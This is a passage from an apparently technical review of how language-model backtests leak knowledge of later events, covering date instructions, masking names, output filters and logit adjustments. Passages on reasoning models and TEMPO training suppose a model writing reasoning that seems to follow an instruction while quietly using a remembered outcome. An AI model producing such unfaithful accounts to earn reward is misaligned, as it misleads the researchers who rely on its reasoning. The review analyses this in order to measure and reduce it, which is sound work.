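Results seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. On the causal questions in Gao, Zhang and colleagues' study, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI o3 succeeded about 71% and 51% of the time, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse than the others, with a gap of 0.086 against 0.064 when neither group had to write out its reasoning. In Asai and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score on the causal questions.

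Much of the conflict between the first two comes from their different measures. Gao, Zhang and colleagues measured whether the model changed its answer. A model that works through the Olympics question can notice that the pandemic came after 2018 and switch from 2021 to the older answer, 2020. A forecast has no older answer to find. If a model's memory of the outcome has pushed its probability up to 0.95, it cannot work out the number it would otherwise have given by reasoning about dates. Reasoning can therefore help a model apply the rule in its text while the probability stays distorted.

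Li and colleagues suggest that training is a further reason. Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers and for following instructions, and a model that has memorised an outcome can earn both rewards by writing reasoning that appears to follow the instruction but arrives at the remembered answer. This is plausible, but the study does not test it. The larger gap could also arise because the reasoning models remembered more outcomes, even if they were no worse at ignoring them. The comparison is also rough, because it sets three models classed as reasoning models against six others, two of which are gpt-oss models that OpenAI released as reasoning models.

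A difference in measures cannot explain why step-by-step prompts did harm, because Asai and colleagues also counted changed answers and took their questions from the same collection. With those prompts, GPT-4o fell from 57% to 29%. The explanation is probably that asking a model to reason is different from training it to. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, and DeepSeek-V3 were built from the same base model, so they should have memorised much the same events, yet R1 did about five times as well. Asai and colleagues suspect that when an ordinary model reasons step by step, it brings up later facts. Once it has written that the pandemic delayed the Games, "2021" is the natural continuation. A model trained to check its own work has a better chance of catching this.

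Step-by-step prompts did help on some direct questions. "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4o's success rate from 65% to 71% on facts that had changed, and Llama's from 72% to 82% on denying historical events. The same explanation may apply, because on such questions the model needs to recall an event's date to apply the rule.

### Naming the thing to forget

A prompt can also name what the model should disregard, instead of giving a date. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes a method of this kind for text classification, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt repeats a training example with a wrong label, alongside other examples with correct labels, so that the model will treat the mislabelled example as if it had never trained on it.

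*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach with facts. The model was supposed to reply "forgot" to questions about a named item and answer other questions normally. A plain instruction never produced this reply in Llama 2 7B. Adding five examples to the prompt produced it 90% of the time, but the model then answered only 25% of the other questions correctly. Training the model to respond to special markers around the item gave a better balance, with 85% "forgot" replies and 80% correct answers to other questions. In these trained models, the correct answer was present in the middle layers and remained until the last layer turned it into "forgot". The paper describes this as pretending to forget.

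Listing facts in the prompt for the model to forget suits a company that wants to hide a few specific facts from certain users, but not a backtest, where the prompt would have to list every relevant event after the as-of date. The list would also reveal the outcomes, since a prompt to forget that Finland joined NATO in 2023 contains that fact.

### Where an instruction may be good enough

Prompting does help. In all four studies, at least one form of instruction reduced the use of later information, and the recall-based prompts show that better wording reduces it further. Reasoning models have also become much better at applying dates. This may be enough for some purposes.

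Role-play is the clearest of these. A museum that wants visitors to talk to Darwin as he was in 1882 needs a model whose answers leave out DNA, even if its weights still contain the double helix. In *TimeChara* (2024), a test of characters set at a particular point in their story, models including GPT-4o revealed later facts, such as when Harry Potter mentioned his wife while still in his fifth year at school. But readers can see these mistakes, and developers can count them and work on reducing them. The same is true of plain factual questions, such as who was president in 2022, because anyone can look up the right answer.

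Developers can also train models to obey cutoffs better. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had two Qwen models write several answers to each question, each with a list of dated claims. The reward counted accuracy only if none of the answers to a question contained a claim from after the cutoff. Otherwise, an answer with n such claims earned exp(−0.5n), which is 1 for none and about 0.61 for one. Across predictions of share returns, athletes' salaries and court decisions, this training cut the share of post-cutoff claims from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

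That is a large improvement in what the models write, but their forecasts may rely on memory as much as before. The second part of the reward is for accuracy on past events whose outcomes the model may remember, so a model could earn it by using a remembered outcome without mentioning it. In the test on shares, where guessing scores 0.5, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.584 with a date instruction and 0.625 after the training. On shares from after its cutoff, the untrained model scored 0.476. Zhang and Stadie attribute the difference between 0.625 and 0.476 to prediction from permitted evidence, but unmentioned use of memory would produce the same scores. Testing the trained model on the later shares would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the control used only the untrained model.

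For business questions, the remaining leakage may well be too small to matter, since Li and colleagues found a remaining gap of only 0.010. But they could measure that gap only because they also had questions from after every model's cutoff, and a researcher with enough of those can score the model on them without telling it to ignore anything. Without such questions, a researcher cannot tell whether the remaining gap is closer to 0.010 or to 0.111. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can determine, from any set of answers given under such instructions, what the model would have said without the later information.

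## Hiding names and dates from the model

A cutoff instruction leaves every cue in the prompt. If a researcher asks a model to judge a 2019 headline about Google as of 2019, the prompt still contains "Google" and "2019", and both affect what the model recalls. Input masking removes these cues so that the model has nothing to connect with Google's later results.

Finance researchers like hiding names and dates because it is fairly easy and can be used with the best commercial models. *Profit Mirage* and similar results gave them a reason to do it. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026), for example, replaces Apple's ticker, AAPL, with "STOCK_0026" before its trading agents receive any data.

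### From replacing names to rewriting the text

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, used a simple form of masking when they asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. Their program replaced the company's official name, shortened forms such as "Costco" and abbreviations such as "IBM" with "Blahblahblah". It also looked up as many as 20 of the company's products in a public Google database and replaced their names, since a headline about a new iPhone would identify Apple.

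One of their headlines read "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Xbox; Microsoft stock slips". After masking, it read "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Blahblahblah; Blahblahblah stock slips". The program left the name of the game unmasked, and anyone who knows that Halo is a Microsoft series can fill in both blanks.

A more thorough approach uses software to replace every name, place, date and number in a text with a numbered placeholder. In *Entity Neutering* (2025), Joseph Engelberg, Asaf Manela, William Mullins and Luka Vulicevic went further by having a language model mask the text and also rewrite it. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure in up to three rounds. In each round, one model masks the text and another tries to name the company and the date. If the second model gets either right, the first paraphrases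 the text to remove recognisable phrases, and the second guesses again. If it still succeeds, the next round uses stricter masking.

They show the results on a call in which Apple's executives discussed the company's earnings with investors:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | "Apple's most recently filed annual report on Form 10-K" |
| Tagged and replaced | "ORG_1's most recently filed DATE_2 report on Form 10-K" |
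| Masked and rewritten | "Entity_A's most recent annual report on Form 10-K" |

The tagging software mislabelled "annual" as a date and removed it. Both methods left "Form 10-K" in place, which shows that the company reports to the US securities regulator.

*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes a variant that swaps names between texts, so that an article about one company carries the name of another. The swapped text reads more naturally than text with placeholders, but a real name may well lead the model to recall information about the wrong company. Similarly, when Jia put false dates on economic data, the models' pessimism tended to follow the false date.

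### Recognising a company without its name

Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening remarks from an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a US furniture company, and replaced the names, numbers, locations and dates with placeholders, a method called entity neutering. Given this text, GPT-4o correctly identified the company and the date, the first quarter of 2018.

No single detail in the text gives this away, but together the details quickly narrow the possibilities. The speaker mentions production bottlenecks, a retail division, a wholesale backlog, a large order that the customer asked to delay, design centres and a change in the tax laws. Many companies have a retail division, but few also have a wholesale business and call their shops design centres. The tax change fits the US corporate tax cut at the end of 2017. Suppose a transcript could come from any of 3,000 companies in any of 70 quarters,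 or 210,000 possibilities. Five independent clues that each fit one possibility in twelve would be enough to single out one.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues repeated the test on calls from January 2006 to September 2023, all from before GPT-4o's training cutoff:

| Calls by | Company identified | Year identified |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% |
| Meta | 100% | 73% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% |
| Largest third of companies | 66% | 45% |
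| Middle third | 41% | 40% |
| Smallest third | 31% | 33% |

The dates were probably easier to recover than the table suggests. GPT-4o got both the quarter and the year right for 93% of Apple's calls, but for only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. Someone who knew the year and guessed the quarter would do much better. The likely reason is that Apple reports its first-quarter results around January, so its fiscal quarter numbers match the calendar quarters in which it holds the calls, while Meta's and Microsoft's do not. If the researchers dated each call by when it took place, many of the answers marked wrong may have been the quarter that the executives were discussing.

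Masking worked better on news headlines, which are short and often routine. When GPT-4o read at least ten masked headlines about one company from one month, it named the company correctly 70% of the time for seven of the biggest technology companies, but only 8% of the time for small and medium-sized ones. With one headline at a time, it was right 7.53% of the time for the largest tenth of companies. A random guess would have been right 1.41% of the time, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.01% of the time. For the smallest tenth, the model was right 0.57% of the time, against 0.20% for a random guess.

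A model can recognise the company in a text it was not trained on. Given the monthly groups of headlines, GPT-4o identified 28% of companies in the last 21 months before its cutoff and 29% in the months after it, although the later sample was small. It evidently worked from general knowledge of what companies sell and do. Recognising a company is not in itself lookahead bias, but it lets the model use whatever its weights contain about how that company later fared.

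Other researchers hid companies much more successfully. Engelberg and his co-authors neutered more than 500,000 financial news articles and found that ChatGPT and other models then named the right company no more often than chance, according to the abstract of a talk by Mullins at the Universidad de Chile. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could name 67% of the companies in earnings calls after tagging and replacing, but only 9% after rewriting.

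The gap between 9% and Apple's 100% probably has several causes. Apple is unusually easy to recognise, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues used GPT-4o as the guesser, while Wu and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini for both the rewriting and the final test. A text passes if one model, given one prompt, fails to recognise it, so a more capable model might still succeed.

Capable models don't always identify masked data, though. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested whether ten leading models could identify stocks from masked trading data. The best model's five guesses included the right stock 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date more than 1.5% of the time. Both figures were close to chance. An executive's speech probably contains many more distinctive details than masked market data.

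### Why an unrecognised text can still be unsafe

Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for valid masking. The masked task must be future-invariant, so that later training would not change the answer. The model must also show detectable skill, which means that its accuracy on the masked texts has to exceed what it could achieve without any ability:

p_mask > p₀

If a model does no better than a coin flip on masked texts, the researcher cannot tell whether the model is a poor forecaster or the masking removed everything a good forecaster would need.

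A masked text that meets both conditions can still change the question. Judging whether "Blahblahblah" will benefit from a merger is different from judging whether Allergan will. If the model would have given the same answer about the original text using only what people knew at the time, the researcher has the forecast they wanted. Otherwise, the test is not a backtest of the original task and shows only that the model has some skill with anonymous texts, which may still be worth knowing.

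Future-invariance is the harder condition to check, because hiding the company's name may not be enough. For example, executives at a US mortgage lender might mention borrowers with poor credit and a rise in late payments in a 2007 earnings call. Dozens of lenders might have said this, so a model could easily fail to name the right one, and a re-identification test would then count the text as successfully masked. But many such lenders collapsed soon afterwards, and a model trained on accounts of the crisis can lower its forecast for all of them without identifying the company.

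GPT-4o-mini could rarely identify the company from the transcripts that Wu and colleagues had rewritten, but it could still name the industry 44% of the time. An industry and a rough date can be enough for a model to recall a lot about what happened next. For example, if a model trained on later data works out that a text comes from an airline in January 2020, it can infer most of what matters about the airline's next twelve months from what it learned about the COVID-19 pandemic.

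Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore regard re-identification tests as one-sided, because a test can prove that the model still connects the text with memorised information about the company, but cannot prove that masking has worked. Engelberg and his co-authors compared masked articles with the originals using only the texts that a model failed to recognise, but this does not help, because the model may have used other clues. A researcher also needs an argument that no such clues remain, which is hard to make for a 9,000-word transcript, though perhaps not for a single line about a dividend.

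They also tried reducing headlines to their economic meaning. For example, GPT-4o rewrote news of Amazon launching the Kindle in Mexico as a sentence about a firm gaining revenue from new consumers, and another model masked the details. GPT-4o then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall that day. Across seven large technology companies, it was right 51–58% of the time, which the researchers count as detectable skill. But for Microsoft, the figure was 50.7% over about 1,300 days, no better than guessing.

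GPT-4o could still name Apple from 46% of the sentences about Apple, and the researchers conclude that this method fails too. The evidence is weaker than for earnings calls. A model that always answered "Apple" would score 100% on Apple's headlines, and GPT-4o named Nvidia correctly only 0.6% of the time. Across the largest tenth of companies, it did slightly worse than always naming the company with the most headlines would have done.

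### When masking improves the forecast

One would expect masking to lower returns in a backtest, since it takes away hindsight. Glasserman and Lin found the opposite. They simulated buying a stock for a day after news that GPT-3.5 judged good and betting against it after news judged bad, ignoring trading costs. The model's training data ended in September 2021. The table shows average daily returns:

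| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | January 2015–September 2021 | 0.25% | 0.31% |
| Thomson Reuters | January 2015–September 2021 | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| Collected from the web | October 2021–December 2022 | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021–December 2022 | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Only the Thomson Reuters difference before the cutoff is significant at the 5% level. Two others are close to significant, and the web headlines after the cutoff show no clear difference.

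Glasserman and Lin attribute the result to what they call the distraction effect. The headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neutral. A model might label it bad news because it has memorised the disappointing results, which is lookahead bias, or good news merely because it associates Google with success, which is distraction. Distraction covers any way in which general knowledge of a company changes how the model interprets the text, and it can help or hurt.

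One example is Pfizer's $160 billion deal to buy Allergan, another drug company. GPT-3.5 rated the original headline bad for Allergan's shares, citing debt and the difficulty of combining the companies. When "Blahblahblah" replaced "Allergan", it rated the news good. The shares rose 6%, then fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. The model may have been drawing on knowledge of the collapse, which was misleading for a one-day trade.

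Because masking's advantage mostly faded after the cutoff, Glasserman and Lin think much of the distraction came from knowledge of the future. Their result shows that later knowledge can make a forecast worse as well as better, so it is no evidence that the original headlines were free of contamination. The masked web headlines led to wrong calls more often than the originals did (39% against 18%), but the model's worst mistakes came when it could see the name. The average loss was 2.4% when the original headline led to a wrong call and the masked one to a neutral answer, and 1.0% in the reverse case.

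Engelberg and his co-authors also found that masking removes little useful information. Among articles that the models could not identify, the tone of the original and masked versions agreed more than 90% of the time, and the two versions predicted returns about equally well. The researchers treat the difference in predictive power between the original and masked versions as an upper bound on lookahead bias.

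This bound is less secure than it sounds, because the difference combines several effects:

advantage of the original text = hindsight removed + information lost − harmful distraction removed

Suppose hindsight raises the model's accuracy on the original text by 5 points and distraction lowers it by 5. If masking removes both effects and loses no information, the model is equally accurate on both versions, and the supposed upper bound on lookahead bias is zero even though the bias is 5 points. The bound is also too low if hindsight still helps the model on the masked text, unless the lost information lowers accuracy enough to make up for it. If masking loses a lot of information, the bound holds but may be much too high.

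### What masking takes away

Wu and colleagues measured the information lost through masking by using earnings calls from after the models' cutoff, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised. In their example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful management at a very profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", which no longer shows which kind of company is making the cuts.

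The main test used 2,488 calls from November 2023 to December 2024. GPT-4o-mini read each call and estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would lower the company's credit rating within a year. The table shows how much the actual chance of a downgrade rose for each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) increase in the model's estimate. A larger number means the estimate was more informative.

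| What the model read | Rise in the chance of a downgrade |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 6.1 points |
| Only numbers and dates left unmasked | 5.8 points |
| Only people and organisations left unmasked | 5.8 points |
| Only places left unmasked | 4.9 points |
| Everything tagged and replaced | 4.7 points |
| Masked and rewritten | 4.9 points |

Full masking weakened the signal by about a fifth. When the researchers used the original and masked estimates together, the masked ones added nothing detectable. The signal weakened more with o3-mini, a reasoning model, whose figure fell from 7.0 points to 4.6 after tagging and replacing.

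To see what had changed, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score ten kinds of credit risk and quote a passage in support of each score. Masking often changed which passage the model quoted. For competitive position, only about a third of the quotations stayed the same. Even when the model quoted the same passage, it tended to score the masked version more pessimistically, and the researchers attribute roughly three-fifths of the lost predictive power to such changes in interpretation. A masked forecast may therefore differ from the original simply because the model misinterpreted the text.

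Masking did not seem to remove any bias. If GPT-4o-mini had remembered downgrades, its estimates should have been more accurate for the period before its training cutoff than for the period after, and they were not. But the margin of error is wide enough that a memory effect equal to 40% of the original signal would also fit the data.

Wu and colleagues' results conflict less with Engelberg's than they seem to. Wu and colleagues found that masking weakened the relationship between a call's tone and the share price reaction by only about 6%. A headline or a call often makes clear whether the news is good without naming the company. Predicting a credit downgrade depends more on who is speaking and how large the figures are.

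They also propose a way to find the documents that masking has damaged most. Let R be the model's score for the original text and A its score for the masked one, both put on a standard scale, and let ρ be the correlation between the two across all documents. Then

gap = |A/ρ − R|.

In the downgrade test, masked scores were less informative where the gap was large. Calculating the gap requires no outcome data, so a researcher can do it for any collection of texts. For texts from before the cutoff, however, a large gap might also mean that masking removed hindsight, as intended.

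The most informative details in a text are often also the ones that identify it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that "a company reported weak demand" is almost useless to a forecaster, while "a smartphone maker reported weak China demand in Q4 2018" is useful but obviously refers to Apple. Leaving numbers in recovered most of the lost signal in Wu and colleagues' test, but an exact revenue figure can identify a company and quarter as surely as a name.

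Some researchers mask only part of a text. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) studies reports in which analysts explain changes to their share price targets. It hides the company's name, its ticker and anything that reveals the target, but keeps the other financial forecasts and the explanations, which are most of what makes a report worth reading. Someone with a database of old forecasts could probably still identify many of the companies, and a model that had memorised enough of those forecasts might too.

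## Filtering or adjusting what the model says

Output masking lets the model read the original text and controls what it writes. This avoids having to guess which clues would lead the model to recall later events, as masking the input text requires. The methods range from filtering the finished output to changing the probabilities used to pick each token.

### Blocking copied text

In 2022 GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter that withheld a suggestion if about 150 characters of it matched code from the training data. GitHub had not disclosed exactly how the filter worked, so Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a stricter one, called MemFree, for their paper *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Each time the model picks a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the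 training data. If so, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

Searching 800 gigabytes of training text at every step would be far too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a sequence stored in it but occasionally reports one that isn't there. They cut the filter's size from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6 by storing only sequences that occurred repeatedly.

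MemFree blocked exact copies, but the models still produced memorised passages with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and", without being prompted to evade the filter. When the filter blocks a token, the next most probable one is often a trivial variant, and the model can then continue the passage. In 0.16% of samples, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original. Copilot's filter let through a software licence with odd capitals and misspellings.

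Later work has confirmed the weakness. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that paraphrases and minor edits may get past MemFree, and the near-verbatim tests by Cooper and colleagues find far more memorised text than exact matching does. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) aims only to remove long quotations from a copyrighted collection. Its method repeatedly searches the output for them and removes them, with a guarantee that none are left. This is enough for a company that only wants to avoid publishing long copies, because it can compare the output with the originals regardless of what the weights contain.

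### Training a model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline certain requests. According to *Obliviate* (2025), companies rely mainly on filters and this training to keep copyrighted text out of their models' output. The training changes the weights, but the text can remain in them. Refusals also sometimes fail when a request differs from those the model learned to decline.

When a model refuses to answer in a backtest, a forecast is missing, and the missing forecasts are unlikely to be random. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for month-end share prices from 1990 to 2023, it gave no answer for 36% of the prices in the smallest fifth of companies and 19% in the largest fifth. The model was presumably unsure of those prices rather than trained to withhold them, but trained refusals would affect a sample in a similar way. A researcher who dropped the unanswered questions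 would be left with too many of the companies that the model remembers best.

### Why a filter cannot catch a forecast

Suppose a model without hindsight would give a company a 60% chance of beating its profit target. The model in use has memorised that the company beat it, and answers 90%. For another company, the same model answers 90% because the sales figures are excellent. The two outputs are identical, so a filter that checks only the outputs cannot block the first and pass the second.

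Blocking every confident forecast would remove the good forecast too. A filter with access to the outcomes could pick out suspiciously accurate answers, but the score would then depend on the information given to the filter. To separate the two forecasts, a method has to use something other than the number, such as the reasoning behind it.

### Checking when each claim became known

Zhang and colleagues built TimeSPEC, a system that corrects forecasts using their claim-by-claim test of models' reasoning, mentioned earlier in connection with cutoff instructions. It sorts claims into nine types. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of US Supreme Court justices, pass automatically, while claims that state the outcome or its consequences fail automatically. For other claims, such as those about a company's revenue, the system needs the date the information became public.

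A language model checks whether the date attached to a claim is plausible, and doubtful cases go to a web search. Vague dates are treated as the latest day they could refer to, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.

One question, set as of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model Qwen3.5-35B made seven claims. Three described events in August and passed. Three were about a settlement with the US financial regulator that the model had dated to late August. These failed because a search showed that the settlement became public on 29 September. The seventh claim mentioned a $20 million fine, which revealed the answer.

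To score leakage, Zhang and colleagues measure how much each claim contributes to the forecast. They ask the model to forecast from different subsets of the claims, and average the change that a claim makes over all the orders in which the claims could be added. This average is the claim's Shapley value, φ. The leakage score is

sum of |φ| for the late claims / sum of |φ| for all claims.

Suppose claim A alone moves the forecast by 0.2, claim B alone by 0.1, and both together by 0.4. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. B's Shapley value is 0.15. If only A is late, the leakage score is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%. In the Musk case, the score was 46%.

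TimeSPEC first lets the model search the web, filtered to pages from before the as-of date, and draft a forecast with reasons. If any claim in the draft fails the check, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. Finally, a model makes the forecast from the question and the approved claims.

Filtered search was itself a source of later information, because web pages often carry the wrong date or contain later edits. On questions from after the models' cutoffs, where the weights could not contain the outcomes, forecasts with filtered search but no claim checking had leakage scores of 16.7–18.5%. On 1,942 older questions, claim checking cut the leakage scores of three models from 4.7–13.1% to 0.8–1.8%. Accuracy, measured as 100 × (1 − Brier score), fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

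The researchers also tried three tasks that depend on later information to different degrees. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and the leakage score is in brackets:

| Task | Date instruction only | With filtered search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Predicting basketball players' salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
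| Predicting court decisions | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Compared with filtered search alone, TimeSPEC lost 0.111 on shares, 0.194 on salaries and 0.017 on court decisions. Zhang and colleagues use these losses to measure how much of the earlier performance came from contamination. That is plausible for the court cases, where old precedents and arguments contain most of the information a forecaster needs. The losses on shares and salaries are harder to interpret.

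Kevin Durant's 2019 contract was worth about $41.1 million a year. With only a date instruction, the model predicted $41.0 million, citing both the contract itself and the league's maximum salary for a player of Durant's experience, about $39.9 million. TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million. The maximum salary was public before the as-of date, and a forecaster without hindsight could have used it to come close, so at least some of the accuracy lost with TimeSPEC seems to have come from legitimate knowledge.

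The share rankings raise the opposite worry. TimeSPEC scored 0.613, compared with an average of 0.5 for random rankings, in a period when an unforeseen pandemic drove prices. In one case it ranked five health-care shares as of 1 December 2019 and put Moderna first, citing the share's recovery during 2019. Moderna did come first, because of its COVID-19 vaccine programme. The choice may have been sound judgement or luck, but even with a leakage score of zero, memory could have determined the ranking while the approved claims supplied the explanation.

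TimeSPEC cannot rule this out, because its last step is a prompt telling a model to use only the approved evidence, and the model's weights still contain everything else. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as a closed world, in which no unchecked knowledge can influence the answer. They are more accurate in their list of limitations, where they say that the system blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

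### Adjusting the probabilities

A program can change the token probabilities while the model is writing, instead of checking the finished text. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this to prevent copying. It runs a capable model, which may have memorised books, alongside a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The program picks each token from a blend of the two models' probabilities, and a budget limits how far the blend can move from the safe model over the whole text. In tests on 16 copyrighted novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the capable model and the safe one, and the text stayed almost as fluent.

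A backtest could use a small point-in-time model as the safe one, but the budget would protect a forecast much less well than a novel. He and colleagues measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a yes-or-no forecast, where the safe model's probability is s and the blend's is p, this is

p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.95 uses 0.20 of the budget. If the safe model gives each token a probability of 0.1, reproducing a 50-token passage with certainty uses 50 × ln 10, or about 115. A budget far too small to allow the passage could therefore easily allow the change in the forecast.

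Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, designed a method specifically for backtests. They fine-tune two small models, one on text that the large model should forget and the other on text that it should retain. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. The method changes the large model's logits to

large model's logit + α × (retain model's logit − forget model's logit),

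where α sets the strength of the correction. This multiplies each token's probability by (retain probability / forget probability)^α, after which the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the large model gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.1, so the odds of "up" are 9 to 1. The forget model gives "up" 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the retain model gives it 0.5, or even odds. With α = 1, the corrected odds are 9/4, which is a probability of 0.69. With α = 2, they are 9/16, or a probability of 0.36, and the forecast changes to "down". Choosing the right α would require knowing what a model without the later information would have answered.

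Merchant and Levy tested the method on company takeovers that Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had memorised. When two 4-billion-parameter models made the correction, Gemma named the real takeover targets much less often, and its score on a general test barely changed. The two small models add only about 30% to the computation per token. On a set of news articles, even simple tables of three-token sequences worked well in their place.

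They call this inference-time unlearning, but it is a form of output masking because the large model's weights do not change. The method assumes that the difference between the two small models reflects memory of later events, and that the same difference, multiplied by α, separates the large model from one trained without those events. This is reasonable for the name of a takeover target, but much less so for a weak association between a company and good management, which a large model may have learned from thousands of articles that the small models never saw.

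The method is also sensitive to format. If the large model is about to write a company's name and a small model predicts a ticker symbol, the correction can be mostly noise. The same problem could easily affect a written probability, whose value depends on one or two digits, and Merchant and Levy did not test probability forecasts. Their experiment on choosing airline shares reduced the influence of reports from 2014–2016 in favour of reports from 2022–2024, which is the opposite of what a backtest needs.

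### Contrasting a model with its own memory

FINCAD needs no extra models. It comes from Li and colleagues, the Edinburgh team behind *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, and runs one model on two prompts. One prompt contains the financial data for a trading decision. The other leaves out the data and tells the model to recall what it knows about the share and the date. The team used an automatic search to find the wording that best brought out memorised share movements. The program then picks tokens using

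(1 + α) × logits with the data − α × logits from memory.

If the model gives "buy" a probability of 0.8 with the data and 0.9 from memory alone, and "sell" is the only alternative, then setting α = 1 lowers the probability of "buy" to 0.64. If both prompts give 0.9, it stays at 0.9 for any α. The method therefore assumes that memory affects the answer more when the data are missing. The formula makes no correction when a memory is so strong that the data make no difference, which is the worst case for a backtest.

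FINCAD chooses α separately for each share and date. The model completes a sentence about whether the share went up or down after that date, and α rises if the model is more confident than usual about that company. The correction is weaker if the model is equally confident about a company at all dates, since this may only reflect a general belief, such as that Nvidia is a strong company. But a model that remembered a company's whole price history equally well would also be equally confident at all dates, so FINCAD would hardly correct it.

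The team tested the method on five large technology companies from 2010 to 2020, starting with $100,000 for each. With Qwen2.5-14B, the correction cut the final value of the Nvidia account from $1.09 million to $237,000, and cut the five accounts by an average of 45%. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, it left three of the accounts unchanged and slightly raised the other two. A method that removed hindsight would produce this pattern. However, an investor who held the shares from 2010 to 2020 would have beaten the uncorrected model on all five, so it is unclear how much the model gained from hindsight. Li and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of any change in returns came from memory.

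The ranking of eleven models is better evidence. FINCAD raised the correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings from 0.78 to 0.85. Anonymising the companies lowered it to 0.55, and a stronger cutoff instruction lowered it to 0.48. But the sample is small, and FINCAD made no improvement when Qwen2.5-14B was excluded. FINCAD can also damage other abilities. At a fixed strength, it lowered a small DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics problems by 21 points, although most models' average scores across five general tests changed little.

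Both methods need the model's logits, so a researcher who receives only text from a commercial model cannot use either method. Li and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The leading models are far larger and have probably memorised more.

### When the output is not text

Some uses of a language model produce no text. Finance researchers, for example, use a language model to turn news into embeddings, which are vectors that represent the text, and then use the embeddings as inputs to ordinary statistical models that predict returns. In this case there is no output text to filter and no next-token probability to adjust.

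Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether embeddings contain memorised economic data. They wrote unfinished sentences that named an indicator and a date but stopped before the figure, for example one about US GDP growth in the last quarter of 2020, and computed their embeddings with an OpenAI model. For each month or quarter, they fitted a regression to the previous five years of embeddings and actual figures, and used it to predict the next figure. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values:

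| Series | Embedding of date and indicator | Embedding of date alone | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.892 | 0.882 | 0.333 |
| Unemployment | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.385 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.857 |
| GDP growth | −0.114 | −0.124 | −0.074 |

The embeddings predicted inflation and unemployment far better than a five-year average did. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see this as evidence of memorisation, and argue that the model has linked dates to the state of the economy. But the second column suggests a simpler explanation. Neighbouring months probably have similar embeddings, so the regression could do well by predicting values close to the latest ones it was fitted to. This works for inflation and unemployment because they change slowly. GDP growth varies much more from quarter to quarter, and the embeddings were useless for predicting it.

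Another of their tests is harder to explain in this way. They embedded sentences that paired a date with a closing value of the S&P 500, then used a program to turn the embeddings back into text. In the most favourable setting, the program exactly recovered 74% of the sentences when the date and value belonged together, and 50% when the dates were random. The same setting showed no such advantage for inflation figures. Embeddings may well carry memorised outcomes, but a convincing test would have to show that they do better than a forecast that repeats last month's figure, and that this advantage disappears after the embedding model's training cutoff.

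## Changing the weights to make a model forget

Prompts, masks and filters leave the later information in the weights. Unlearning is an attempt to remove it by changing the weights, without the cost of training a new model. Researchers developed it mainly to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge, and most of the evidence on whether it works comes from those uses.

### What counts as forgetting

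An unlearning request splits the training data D into a forget set F, whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, which is everything else. If A is the training procedure, A(D) is the original model. Ye (2026), in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, writes the goal as

U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F)

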